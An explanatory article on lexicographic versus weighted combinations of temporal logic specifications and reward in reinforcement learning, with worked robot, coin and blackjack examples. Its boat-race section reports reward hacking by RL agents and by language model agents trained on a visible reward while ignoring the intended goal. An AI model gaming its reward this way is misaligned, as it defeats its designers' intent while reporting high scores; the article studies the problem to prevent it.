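# Putting a temporal logic specification before task reward in reinforcement learning

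## Specifications, rewards and two ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know in advance. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Reward suits goals that come in amounts, such as parcels delivered or energy saved, but it is rather badly suited to a requirement like "keep visiting every room and never enter the stairwell", because an endless course of behaviour either meets that requirement or does not. Engineers who verify hardware and software write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and for about a decade researchers have also used it to specify tasks for learning agents.

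Many applications need both a specification and a reward, and the two can conflict. The common practice is to combine them into one number. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, object that this erases the distinction between what a task requires and what is merely desirable. The alternative is a lexicographic objective, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The agent maximizes the probability of meeting the specification, and reward decides only among the policies that tie for that maximum.

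### A robot and its reward

As an example, suppose a robot moves around a small building with a lobby, a hall, a coffee room, an office and a stairwell. This extends an example from Voloshin and colleagues, whose robot has to walk between a coffee room and an office forever. Our robot starts in the lobby, where it can wait or try to cross a waxed floor to the hall. If it tries, it reaches the hall with probability 0.9 and slides into the stairwell with probability 0.1, and it can never leave the stairwell. From the hall it can go to the coffee room or the office, and from either room it can return to the hall or stay put. These later moves always succeed.

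This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states S with a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions A, and a function T that gives, for each state and available action, a probability distribution over next states. A labelling L attaches to each state the elementary facts that hold there, here just the name of the place. A policy, which many papers call a strategy, is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it maps the entire history to a probability distribution over the available actions. In the hall, a policy with one bit of memory can alternate between rooms, while a policy that depends only on the current place must send the robot to the same room every time or choose at random.

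Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it waits in the lobby, where it greets visitors, and 2 for every coffee it brings to the office. The first reward depends only on the current state and action. The second depends on the past, since the robot should get it on arriving at the office only if it has been to the coffee room since its last delivery. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite-state machine that reads the labels the agent encounters, changes its own state accordingly, and outputs a reward function at each step or, in the simple version, a number. The robot's machine needs only two states, "empty-handed" and "carrying". Reading "coffee room" moves the machine from the first to the second, and reading "office" moves it back with a reward of 2. The reward depends on history in the MDP alone, but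 it is Markovian over pairs of a place and a machine state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Because a reward machine has finite memory, it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how often the robot has ever visited a state.

There are two usual ways to turn an endless stream of rewards r₁, r₂, … into one score J for a policy π. The discounted reward is

J(π) = E[ r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + … ], with a discount factor λ between 0 and 1,

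and the average reward is the long-run mean per step,

J(π) = lim E[ r₁ + … + r_N ] / N as N grows.

With λ = 0.9, waiting in the lobby forever has a discounted score of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Crossing at once and then delivering coffee without a pause earns nothing with probability 0.1, and otherwise earns 2 on every fourth step, for an expected discounted score of about 3.8. The average scores of the two policies are 1 and 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.45. The discounted score depends heavily on early rewards, while the average does not depend on any finite beginning. A robot that greets visitors for a thousand steps before it crosses still averages 0.45.

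This difference matters in practice for tasks without a natural end. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) argue that discounting favors short-term gains over long-run performance, and that correcting this with a discount factor very close to 1 makes learning slow and sometimes unstable. How close to 1 it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Average reward also has difficulties, because convergence proofs for its learning algorithms need assumptions about which states can reach which others.

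### Specifying infinite behaviour

The designer now adds a specification: the robot must keep visiting both the coffee room and the office, and must stay out of the stairwell. Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds such statements from labels, the ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or", and operators that refer to time. G ("globally") means at every step from now on, and F ("finally") means at some step, now or later. So G¬stairwell forbids the stairwell for good, and F office asks for at least one visit to the office. The combinations are where most of the interest lies. GF office says that at every moment a visit to the office still lies ahead, in other words that the robot visits it infinitely often. FG office says that from some moment on the robot is always in the office. A robot that goes back and forth forever satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The whole specification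 φ reads

φ = G¬stairwell ∧ GF coffee ∧ GF office.

No finite record of the robot's movements can confirm φ. A single step into the stairwell violates it, but after any number of successful rounds the robot could still stop making them. This causes much of the difficulty in learning from such specifications, since a learner only observes finite stretches of behaviour.

A Büchi automaton represents the formula in a form that can run alongside the robot. It is a finite automaton that reads labels one at a time, with some transitions marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for φ needs three states. It stays in q₀ until it reads "coffee", then moves to q₁, where it stays until it reads "office". The transition from q₁ back to q₀ is the accepting one. If it reads "stairwell" in either state, it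 moves to a dead state q₂ and remains there. Every completed coffee-then-office round produces one accepting transition, so infinitely many accepting transitions mean infinitely many visits to both rooms. Büchi automata recognize exactly the omega-regular sets of infinite behaviours, and every LTL formula defines such a set.

Running the MDP and the automaton side by side gives the product. Its states are pairs, such as (hall, q₀) and (hall, q₁). Its transition probabilities are those of the MDP, and the automaton's state is updated at each step. The state now includes the bit of memory that the robot lacked in the hall, so the robot can tell whether it should go for coffee (q₀) or to the office (q₁). A policy that uses only the current state of the product is therefore a policy with memory in the original MDP.

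### Why reaching the right region is enough

In the product, the specification is a condition on the transitions of an infinite run, and end components remove the difficulty of dealing with infinity. An end component is a set of states, with chosen actions for each, such that these actions never lead out of the set and let the agent get from any state in it to any other. In the robot's product, the two rooms and the hall, with their automaton states, form one end component. Waiting in the lobby forms another, and so does lying in the stairwell. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition.

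The highest achievable probability of satisfying the Büchi condition equals the highest achievable probability of reaching an accepting end component. This follows from two standard facts. First, under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, so a run that satisfies the Büchi condition must settle in an accepting one, except in cases of probability zero. Second, once the agent is inside an end component, it has a policy that stays there and takes every transition in the component infinitely often with probability 1. If the component is accepting, this policy satisfies the Büchi condition with probability 1.

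When T is known, this gives a procedure. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), which combines Büchi acceptance and numerical rewards in one machine, first uses a graph search to find the states from which success is certain, then solves a linear program for the others. For the robot, the program reduces to one constraint. Let p be the best probability of success from the lobby. Waiting leaves p unchanged and crossing gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so p is the smallest number with p ≥ 0.9, which is 0.9.

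How well a policy meets the specification depends on its probability of acceptance, regardless of how often it takes accepting transitions. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step, and otherwise fails to accept. The first is better for the specification because it is certain to accept. But giving a reward of 1 per accepting transition and maximizing the average would favor the second, which averages 0.5 per step compared with 0.1 for the first.

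Some omega-regular requirements, including FG office, need a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, whose next state is partly a matter of choice. In the product, the agent has to make that choice as it goes along, without seeing the future. The automaton must therefore be good for MDPs, a condition that Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) define in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. An automaton meets this condition if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of an accepting run in the product equals the best probability that the behaviour itself meets the specification. Their counterexample is an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but requires a correct guess of each next letter. If fair coin flips produce the letters, the true satisfaction probability is 1, but the probability in the product is 0. For FG office a suitable automaton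 exists, because the agent only has to guess when it will be in the office from then on, and it can put off that guess until it can make it true. Every omega-regular requirement has a good-for-MDPs automaton that expresses it.

### The two objectives

Write P(π) for the probability that policy π satisfies the specification and J(π) for its discounted or average reward. The weighted sum picks a number w > 0 and solves

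maximize w·P(π) + J(π) over all policies π.

The lexicographic objective has two stages. It first fixes the best achievable satisfaction probability P* = max P(π), and then solves

maximize J(π) over the policies π with P(π) = P*.

Here are three policies for the robot, scored with average reward. The third pauses in the coffee room for one step each round, so a delivery takes five steps instead of four.

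| Policy | P | J | 0.5·P + J | 1·P + J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lobby forever | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross, then deliver without pausing | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Cross, then deliver with a pause each round | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.26 |

The lexicographic objective selects the second policy. It rules out waiting using P alone, then uses J to break the tie between the other two. The weighted sum also selects the second policy, but only if w exceeds 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61. Below that, it selects waiting, and the robot never attempts its task. The threshold depends on the rewards and the slippery floor, so a designer who does not know the environment cannot determine it from the specification. It also changes with the scale of the rewards. If greeting a visitor gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, w would have to exceed 10.6.

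P* is 0.9 here, and a value below 1 is not unusual. Voloshin and colleagues describe a computer that can send a packet along two routes. On one, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. If the specification is that nobody interferes, the second route is the best choice and succeeds with probability 1 − p. (Average costs alone would produce this choice only if a received packet had a higher cost than a stolen one.) In a finite MDP some policy always attains P*, so the second stage of the lexicographic problem always has candidates. By contrast, a fixed requirement can leave the problem with no solution. If the designer requires P(π) = 1, for example, no policy for the robot qualifies.

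Lowering the required satisfaction probability makes the problem solvable again, but allows the best plan to trade some of that probability for reward. Under P(π) ≥ 0.85, the best plan is to cross with probability 17/18 and otherwise stay in the lobby forever. This raises the average reward from 0.45 to about 0.48 and lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.05, the most the constraint allows.

Under the lexicographic definition, an optimal policy may not exist, for two reasons. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024), which states the objective for continuous control problems, notes that the set of probability-optimal policies can be empty when the model is infinite. The second problem arises even for the small robot when J is discounted. Waiting n steps before crossing leaves P at 0.9 for every n, and with λ = 0.9 each extra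 step raises the discounted reward towards 10. Waiting forever would reach 10 but reduce P to zero. No policy is best, though policies can come arbitrarily close to the limit, so a precise definition takes a supremum in the second stage and requires the learner to find a near-optimal policy.

### Ranking specifications, and ranking a specification above a reward

The literature applies lexicographic order to two problems. The first ranks several specifications φ₁, …, φ_k by importance, with no reward in the ranking. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies by their vectors of satisfaction probabilities: the better policy has the higher probability at the first entry where the vectors differ. The second problem, which is the robot's, ranks one specification above a numerical reward. In the first problem, every entry is a probability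 between 0 and 1, and in a finite MDP a policy with finite memory attains the best vector. In the second, the reward can have any scale, and as the postponed crossing shows, policies may approach the best value without any of them attaining it.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example of how much ranking specifications can sacrifice on the lower-ranked goal. An agent chooses once among three actions. The first reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never goal 2; the second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never goal 1; the third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. With goal 1 ranked first, the lexicographic choice is the first action, which gives up a 0.5 chance of goal 2 for an extra 0.1 on goal 1. A weighted sum with weight w on goal 1 and weight 1 on goal 2 selects the third action for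 any w between 0.6 and 5, and agrees with the ranking only above 5. Whether this is a defect of the ranking depends on the goals. Many designers would accept the trade if goal 1 is "nobody gets hurt", but it looks perverse if both goals are delivery targets.

### Early history

Etessami and colleagues worked on model checking, the algorithmic verification of a system whose transition probabilities are known, and first presented their results in 2007. They showed how to decide, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, whether one policy can satisfy several omega-regular properties, each with a given probability. They also approximated the Pareto curve, the set of probability combinations in which no probability can rise unless another falls. The policies may need both memory and randomization. They credit Courcoubetis and Yannakakis with an earlier, efficient method for maximizing a positive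 weighted sum of such probabilities.

A few years later, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) added costs in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*. Among the policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, they minimized the expected cost between successive visits to a chosen kind of state, such as places where a robot uploads its data. They had to assume that some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, which is the fixed demand discussed above. They obtained an optimal policy only under restrictions they called heavy.

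All this work takes the transition probabilities as given. Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at model-free learning from an LTL formula, which doesn't require estimating those probabilities first. They used deterministic Rabin automata, in which some transitions must recur and others must eventually stop, and they rewarded the first kind and penalized the second. In their 2018 preprint, Hahn and colleagues showed that this scheme can miss the optimal policy. They instead used a Büchi automaton that becomes deterministic once it has taken an accepting transition. This automaton has no transitions to penalize, so they could translate the specification into the task of reaching a single target state. Each accepting transition leads to the target with a small probability 1 − ζ, where the continuation parameter ζ is the probability of carrying on instead. For ζ close enough to 1, a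 policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the target also maximizes the chance of satisfying the specification, and standard algorithms can learn it from experience. Their method handled one omega-regular objective and no task reward. Later papers that rank objectives typically keep a translation of this kind and multiply the higher objective by a large priority weight f, so that a single number reproduces the ranking.

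## How a weighted sum can give up the specification: a patrol robot and a coin bet

How large such a weight must be depends on how much extra reward the agent can get by risking a violation and how likely the violation is. If the weight is too small, the best policy under the weighted sum sacrifices part of the specification for reward, and the training results may not show this.

### A patrol robot and a dangling wire

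*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles as a task where a reward function can easily miss the true objective. Hahn and colleagues give a concrete case in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office floor, A, B, C and D. The corridors form a ring, but an electrical wire hanging from the ceiling makes the one between A and B unsafe. The robot can avoid the wire by walking from A through D and C to B and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire. If the repair works, the robot can patrol in a circuit, but the attempt disables it with probability 1/5.

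A reward machine rewards the robot for every completed round. Its designer presumably wanted a robot that patrols forever, but a robot that tries the repair gets more expected reward, because the shorter rounds more than make up for the risk of breaking down. Hahn and colleagues point out that maximizing the expected total reward is different from maximizing the probability that the reward is positive.

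They do not report the two returns, so the numbers in the following illustration are constructed. Suppose each side of the ring takes five steps. The safe round covers six sides and takes 30 steps, while the circuit covers four sides and takes 20. Each round pays 1 on the step after it ends, the discount factor λ is 0.99, the repair takes no time, and a failed repair ends all reward. A robot whose rounds take n steps collects

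λⁿ + λ²ⁿ + λ³ⁿ + … = λⁿ / (1 − λⁿ),

which is 2.84 for n = 30 and 4.49 for n = 20. The risky policy collects the larger amount only if the repair works, so its expected return is 0.8 × 4.49 = 3.59. That is well above 2.84, and a learner that maximizes reward will go for the wire. It would do so even if the repair failed one time in three, since the break-even risk is about 37 percent. Discounting is not the culprit here. The average reward per step is 1/30, or about 0.033, for the safe policy and 0.8/20 = 0.04 for the risky one.

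Now the designer adds the specification that the robot must visit all four rooms infinitely often. The safe policy satisfies it with probability 1 and the risky policy with probability 0.8. Under the weighted sum w·P + J, the safe policy wins if

w + 2.84 > 0.8w + 3.59,

so w must exceed 0.75/0.2, or about 3.8. With w = 3 the safe policy scores 5.84 and the risky one 5.99. A weight of 3 may sound generous, since it is more than the robot can earn from an endless safe patrol, but it still produces a robot that breaks down one time in five. When Hahn and colleagues ranked the endless patrol above the reward, their learner found the policy that avoids the wire.

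### Rare violations need the largest weights

The same calculation works for any pair of policies. Let π* be a policy with the best satisfaction probability and π a rival with a lower one. The weighted sum prefers π* exactly when

w > (J(π) − J(π*)) / (P(π*) − P(π)).

The weight has to exceed the return gap divided by the probability gap. For the patrol robot, here is what happens as the repair becomes safer:

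| Repair fails with probability | Return of the risky policy | Return gap | Weight needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3.59 | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 1/20 | 4.27 | 1.43 | 28.5 |
| 1/100 | 4.45 | 1.61 | 160 |
| 1/1000 | 4.49 | 1.65 | 1,650 |

The return gap barely changes in the lower rows, but the probability gap keeps shrinking, so the required weight grows roughly in proportion to 1/risk. A violation that happens once in a hundred runs lowers the weighted score by only a hundredth of w on average, so w has to be about a hundred times the gain to outweigh one the robot gets in nearly every run.

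If the designer keeps w fixed, the robot can start taking a risk it used to avoid because that risk has become smaller. With w = 5, the robot takes the long way round when the repair fails 20 percent of the time. If better tools cut the risk below about 17 percent, it starts trying the repair. That is sensible if 5 is what an endless patrol is worth to the office. If 5 was just a number that worked in testing, the robot may now be taking a risk the designer didn't want.

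As with the robot in the lobby, the threshold scales with the reward. Raising the reward from 1 to 10 per round raises the threshold to about 38 for a failure risk of 1/5 and 1,600 for 1/100. With the reward at 1, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the threshold for a risk of 1/5 from 3.8 to about 34, because later rounds then add more to the discounted total.

The weight must also be large enough to rule out every rival policy, and the most obvious rival may not be the one that needs the largest weight. Suppose the wire works loose again after each round, and each repair fails with probability 1/100. A robot that keeps repairing it will eventually break down, so its satisfaction probability is 0, and a weight of about 1.4 is enough to rule it out. But a robot could also repair the wire once, take the short way for one round, and take the long way from then on. This policy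 satisfies the specification with probability 0.99 and raises the robot's return by about 0.27, so ruling it out takes a weight of about 27.

In a proof for their ranked method, Hahn and colleagues use a cruder ratio, the largest possible return gap divided by the smallest relevant probability gap. This ratio covers all rivals at once, but it still requires knowing the environment.

### Why the loss is easy to miss

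Suppose the patrol robot has learned the safe route and then discovers the repair while exploring. Its average return rises from 2.84 to 3.59, and its weighted score with w = 3 rises from 5.84 to 5.99. Both curves look like successful training, but the probability of satisfying the specification falls from 1 to 0.8, which nobody will notice unless they measure it separately.

The satisfaction probability is simple to estimate for tasks that end. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs an automaton alongside each episode, checks whether the automaton ends in an accepting state, and averages these yes-or-no outcomes. This check doesn't work for an endless patrol, which has no final state.

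Even then, finding rare violations takes many test runs. If the robot breaks down in one run out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one breakdown. At one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000. A short evaluation is therefore most likely to miss the hazards that need the largest weights.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent that scored highly while failing at its task. The agent played CoastRunners, a video game whose goal, as most people understand it, is to finish a boat race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,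 timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for progress toward the real goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the reward depends on the change in some measure of progress. With such a reward, ignoring discounting, the agent loses what it gained by moving forward when it goes back, so circling in the lagoon would earn nothing.

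*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the problem. A boat moves one cell at a time on a closed track. It loses 1 point every step and gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. If it steps back and forth on one arrow tile, it nets 1 point every two steps, and it can earn as much this way as by sailing round the track. The environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that counts clockwise motion minus counterclockwise motion and so distinguishes a boat that circles the track from one that goes nowhere, even when both earn the same reward.

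Language models trained on this task fail in the same way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained open-weight models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. For the two largest models, the visible reward converged to about 22, while the hidden reward, which can reach about 50 for completing laps, ended near 0. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the training caused it.

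They also tested a larger model without further training. Explicitly instructing it to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22 but did not remove the failure. A related model that reasons at length before each move reached 48 without being told the goal.

Good and bad policies can earn about the same return even when their network parameters are close together. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) start from a trained network and move through connected regions of parameters where its performance stays about the same. In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, they found a policy that hacks the reward this way.

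### Would a specification have prevented it?

Hahn and colleagues use the boat race as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal specification, often a reward signal, but not the intended one. They propose making the reward for targets subject to an omega-regular requirement that the boat eventually finishes the race, written F finish in LTL. They note that neither a reward machine nor a logical formula can directly express this combination of reward and requirement.

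This would have ruled out the behavior OpenAI saw. A boat that circles forever never finishes, so its satisfaction probability is 0, and under a ranked objective it ranks below any boat with some chance of finishing. But F finish sets no deadline. With a discount factor of 0.99, less than 1 percent of the achievable discounted reward comes after step 500. A boat could therefore circle the lagoon for 500 steps before heading for the finish line, and if it can still reliably get there, it satisfies the specification and gives up almost none of the reward. Like the postponed crossing in the previous section, this behavior is close to optimal under the ranked objective. To get a fast race, the designer has to add a deadline to the formula or a reward for finishing early.

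The gridworld version is trickier still. Requiring the boat to visit every arrow tile infinitely often would not be enough, because the boat could keep sailing most of the way round and then back. The patrol robot covers its four rooms this way on the safe route, which is fine for the robot, but the boat would make no net progress round the track. The designer would need an automaton that tracks direction and takes an accepting transition only after a full clockwise lap. Even this would require only infinitely many laps, with no limit on the time between them. A boat could satisfy it while stepping back and forth for a thousand steps between laps, and since both activities can earn the same reward, the secondary reward gives the boat no reason to hurry. Rewarding laps directly would solve that part of the problem.

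The learner may also never find the right behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao attribute their trained models' failure to exploration, saying that the models discover the back-and-forth trick immediately and never try a complete lap. Neither finer credit for individual steps nor a bonus for varied actions fixed this kind of failure in their tests. Ranking the specification first would make the lap-completing policy the best one, but the learner would still have to find it. If it has never completed a lap, every policy it has tried has a satisfaction probability of 0, so they all tie, and the tie-breaking reward sends it back to the arrow tile.

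### The double coin bet

In the patrol example the designer wanted no trade, so any weight below 3.8 was a mistake. In other problems the designer does want to trade one objective against another. Hahn and colleagues give an example in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has two biased coins, the first landing heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. It can flip both coins up to four times, or set both to heads. Its objectives are that the first coin never shows heads (G¬h₁) and that the second shows heads at some point (F h₂). Each extra flip makes the second objective more likely to be met and the first less likely.

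With n flips, the first objective succeeds with probability (11/12)ⁿ and the second with probability 1 − (3/4)ⁿ. Let a be the weight on the first objective and 1 − a the weight on the second. Going from n flips to n + 1 lowers the first probability by (11/12)ⁿ/12 and raises the second by (3/4)ⁿ/4. The extra flip is worth it when

(1 − a)·(3/4)ⁿ/4 > a·(11/12)ⁿ/12,

which simplifies to a < 3/(3 + (11/9)ⁿ). For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives switching points of 0.75, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.62. The last switch is from four flips to setting both coins to heads. Four flips score 0.706a + 0.684(1 − a), and setting the coins scores 1 − a, so the agent switches when a falls below about 0.31.

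| Choice | First coin never heads | Second coin eventually heads | Best when a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1 | 0 | above 0.75 |
| One flip | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Two flips | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Three flips | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Four flips | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| Set both to heads | 0 | 1 | below 0.31 |

The learned policies match this. At equal weights, Hahn and colleagues report satisfaction probabilities of 0.71 and 0.68, which correspond to four flips. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they report 0.84 and 0.44, which correspond to two flips. In the second case, two flips beat one flip by less than 0.003 in weighted score, while at equal weights the best choice leads by about 0.02. The smaller margin may be why they trained for 150,000 episodes in the second case and 60,000 in the first, though they don't discuss it.

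A lexicographic objective would do poorly here if the designer cares about both coins. If the first objective ranks higher, the agent never flips and has no chance of meeting the second. If the second ranks higher, the agent sets both coins to heads and is certain to fail the first. Neither ranking selects any of the four choices in between.

### Tracing the Pareto curve

The six choices are the corners of the Pareto curve for this problem, and the agent can reach the points between neighbouring corners by randomizing. Suppose the designer wants the first objective to hold with probability at least 0.5 and the second to be as likely as possible under that constraint. The agent should choose four flips with probability about 0.71 and otherwise set both coins to heads, which gives the second objective a probability of about 0.78. No weight makes this mixture the only optimum, because both of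 the choices it combines score the same as it does at the switching point near 0.31, and one of them scores higher at any other weight. A designer with a target like this should impose the constraint directly.

Hahn and colleagues point out that the curve cannot, in general, be computed exactly in polynomial time, so they approximate it by running the learner at many different weights. This works because randomization makes the set of achievable probability pairs convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a fixed a, the pairs with equal weighted score lie on a straight line, and maximizing the score means pushing that line outwards until it just touches the set. Changing a tilts the line so that it touches at a different corner, and every corner of the curve is the best choice for some weight.

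The spacing of the weights matters, however. A sweep over a = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 would find four of the six choices for the coin bet. It would miss one flip and three flips, because the ranges of a that produce them fall between the grid points, so the designer's curve would lack those two corners.

Hahn and colleagues also tried a larger example, a slightly simplified game of blackjack. One objective is to win and the other is not to lose, which a draw also satisfies. They gave winning the weight a and not losing the weight 1 − a, and ran the learner for 15 evenly spaced values of a from 0.01 to 0.99. The game has 3,829 states, and its product with the automata has 61,264. Each value of a took a million training episodes and about 25 seconds, so all 15 took around six minutes. The resulting policies range from cautious to aggressive play.

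The weights have a simple meaning in this game. Every win is also a game not lost, so the weighted score is

a·P(win) + (1 − a)·(P(win) + P(draw)) = P(win) + (1 − a)·P(draw).

The value of a draw, as a fraction of a win, is 1 − a. At a = 0.01 a draw is almost as good as a win, so the agent should play safe, while at a = 0.99 a draw is nearly worthless. A designer who knows the stakes can calculate the right weight from them. For example, if a casino returns nothing for a loss, the bet for a draw, and twice the bet for a win, then a draw is worth half a win, so a = 0.5.

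### When a designer should want the trade

Weights suit blackjack because both objectives are already measured in the same unit. They also suit objectives that matter equally but cannot all be met, since any ranking of them would be arbitrary. Hahn and colleagues use the example of the seven bridges of Königsberg, where the aim is to cross every bridge exactly once, which is known to be impossible. They assign each bridge a weight of 1, so the agent maximizes the expected number of bridges it crosses exactly once, and it learns to cross six that way.

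Even the patrol robot can be such a case. If a failed repair only means buying a new robot, the designer can convert the robot's price into the same units as the reward for a round. If the converted price is below 3.8, trying the repair is the better plan. The designer should still check the learned policy's probability of satisfying the specification, since the price, the scale of the reward or the estimate of the risk could be wrong. But if the wire could also electrocute someone in the corridor, most designers would struggle to express that harm in patrol rounds, and they would have to do so anyway to choose a weight.

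## Ranking several specifications: the grid robot experiments

With a ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how many patrol rounds would offset one electrocution, but standard learning algorithms still need a single number to maximize. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) construct such a number from any ranked list of specifications. Their method uses no separate task reward. Hahn and colleagues extended it in 2023 to handle weights as well.

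### Recording progress and cashing in

Each specification gets its own good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, and all the automata run alongside the environment. With a single specification, each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and, if it does, gives a reward of 1. Using this rule for each automaton separately, with a different reward for each, could make the learner ignore a less important specification. Suppose a robot should fetch coffee infinitely often and, less importantly, recharge infinitely often, with rewards of 10 for coffee and 1 for recharging. If the robot alternates, its run ends about equally often on either one, so its average reward is about 5.5. If it only fetches coffee, its reward is 10. The learner would therefore drop the recharging specification, even though the robot could easily satisfy both.

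Hahn and colleagues therefore add a tracker, which holds one bit per specification. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the corresponding automaton takes an accepting transition, and stays at 1 until the agent "cashes in". The agent may do this whenever at least one bit is 1. It then receives a reward equal to the sum of the weights of the specifications whose bits are 1, and all bits return to 0. A robot that fetches coffee, recharges and then cashes in receives a reward of 11, which is more than it can get for coffee alone.

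The agent has to learn when to cash in. Hahn and colleagues prove that under an optimal policy, all cash-ins within an end component where the agent has settled have the same value. The agent waits to cash in until it has recorded every specification it can keep satisfying there. If the charger is out of reach, it cashes in for coffee alone. Once all the bits are 1, the agent has to cash in, because waiting longer gains nothing and the extra choice would probably slow down learning.

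Cashing in usually pays nothing right away. With probability ζ the run simply carries on, and with probability 1 − ζ it ends and the agent receives the payoff. A run therefore pays at most once, and cashing in twice as often does not double the income. This matters because, as the earlier comparison of two policies showed, the frequency of accepting transitions has no bearing on whether a run meets its specification. With ζ = 0.99, a run that keeps cashing in does so 100 times on average before it ends, by which time the agent has usually settled. As ζ approaches 1, the best expected payoff approaches the highest value of

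f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_k p_k,

where p_i is the satisfaction probability of the i-th specification and f_i is its weight.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward for every action in every state, can maximize this. Its discount factor must be much closer to 1 than ζ is, or the agent will prefer sooner rewards to larger later ones. Hahn and colleagues suggest, for example, 1 − (1 − ζ)², which is 0.9999 for ζ = 0.99. They used 0.999 for the results tabulated below, and 0.995 for blackjack and for the Pareto curve of the coin bet.

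The formula shows that this lexicographic method is also a weighted sum. Unlike the sums of specification and reward in the previous section, it has no reward whose scale could change the balance between the terms, and it has a rule for making the weights large enough.

### How large the weights must be

A positional policy chooses one fixed action in each state, here each state of the product with the automata and the tracker. A finite product has finitely many such policies, and one of them is optimal. It follows that there is a smallest nonzero difference between the probabilities with which any two of them satisfy the same specification. Hahn and colleagues call it p_min. Their rule sets the lowest weight to 1 and makes each higher weight at least 1 + 1/p_min times the next:

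f_k = 1 and f_i ≥ (1 + 1/p_min)·f_{i+1}.

To see why this enforces the ranking, take two positional policies that first differ at rank i, where the better one leads by at least p_min. At each lower rank it can trail by at most 1, so its overall lead in the weighted sum is at least

p_min·f_i − f_{i+1} − f_{i+2} − … − f_k.

The rule makes p_min·f_i at least f_{i+1} + p_min·f_{i+1}. The first term covers the worst possible loss at rank i + 1. The second covers the loss at rank i + 2 in the same way, and so on down the list. After the last rank, p_min·f_k = p_min is left, so the policy that ranks higher always scores at least p_min higher.

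For the coin bet, the smallest gap is between three and four flips on the first objective, where the probability falls from 0.770 to 0.706. So p_min is about 0.064, and the rule gives a weight of about 16.6 on the higher-ranked objective. The switching points calculated earlier show that any weight above 3 is enough. The rule overshoots because it covers a worst case in which one choice leads by only p_min on the higher-ranked objective and loses completely on the lower-ranked one. No pair of choices in the coin bet combines the two.

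The excess grows with the number of specifications because the factors multiply. With p_min at 0.064, three ranked specifications need weights of about 275, 16.6 and 1, and ten would need a top weight of nearly 10¹¹.

### Noise in the top objective

The payoff equals the weighted sum only in the limit as ζ approaches 1, because the agent can claim the reward before its behavior has settled. A robot might record its safety bit on the first step, claim the reward for it, and then walk into danger. If the run ends at that claim, the robot is rewarded for safety even though it would have violated the specification later. According to Hahn and colleagues, the resulting error in each probability is at most (1 − ζ)·E, where E is the largest expected number of such early claims under any positional policy.

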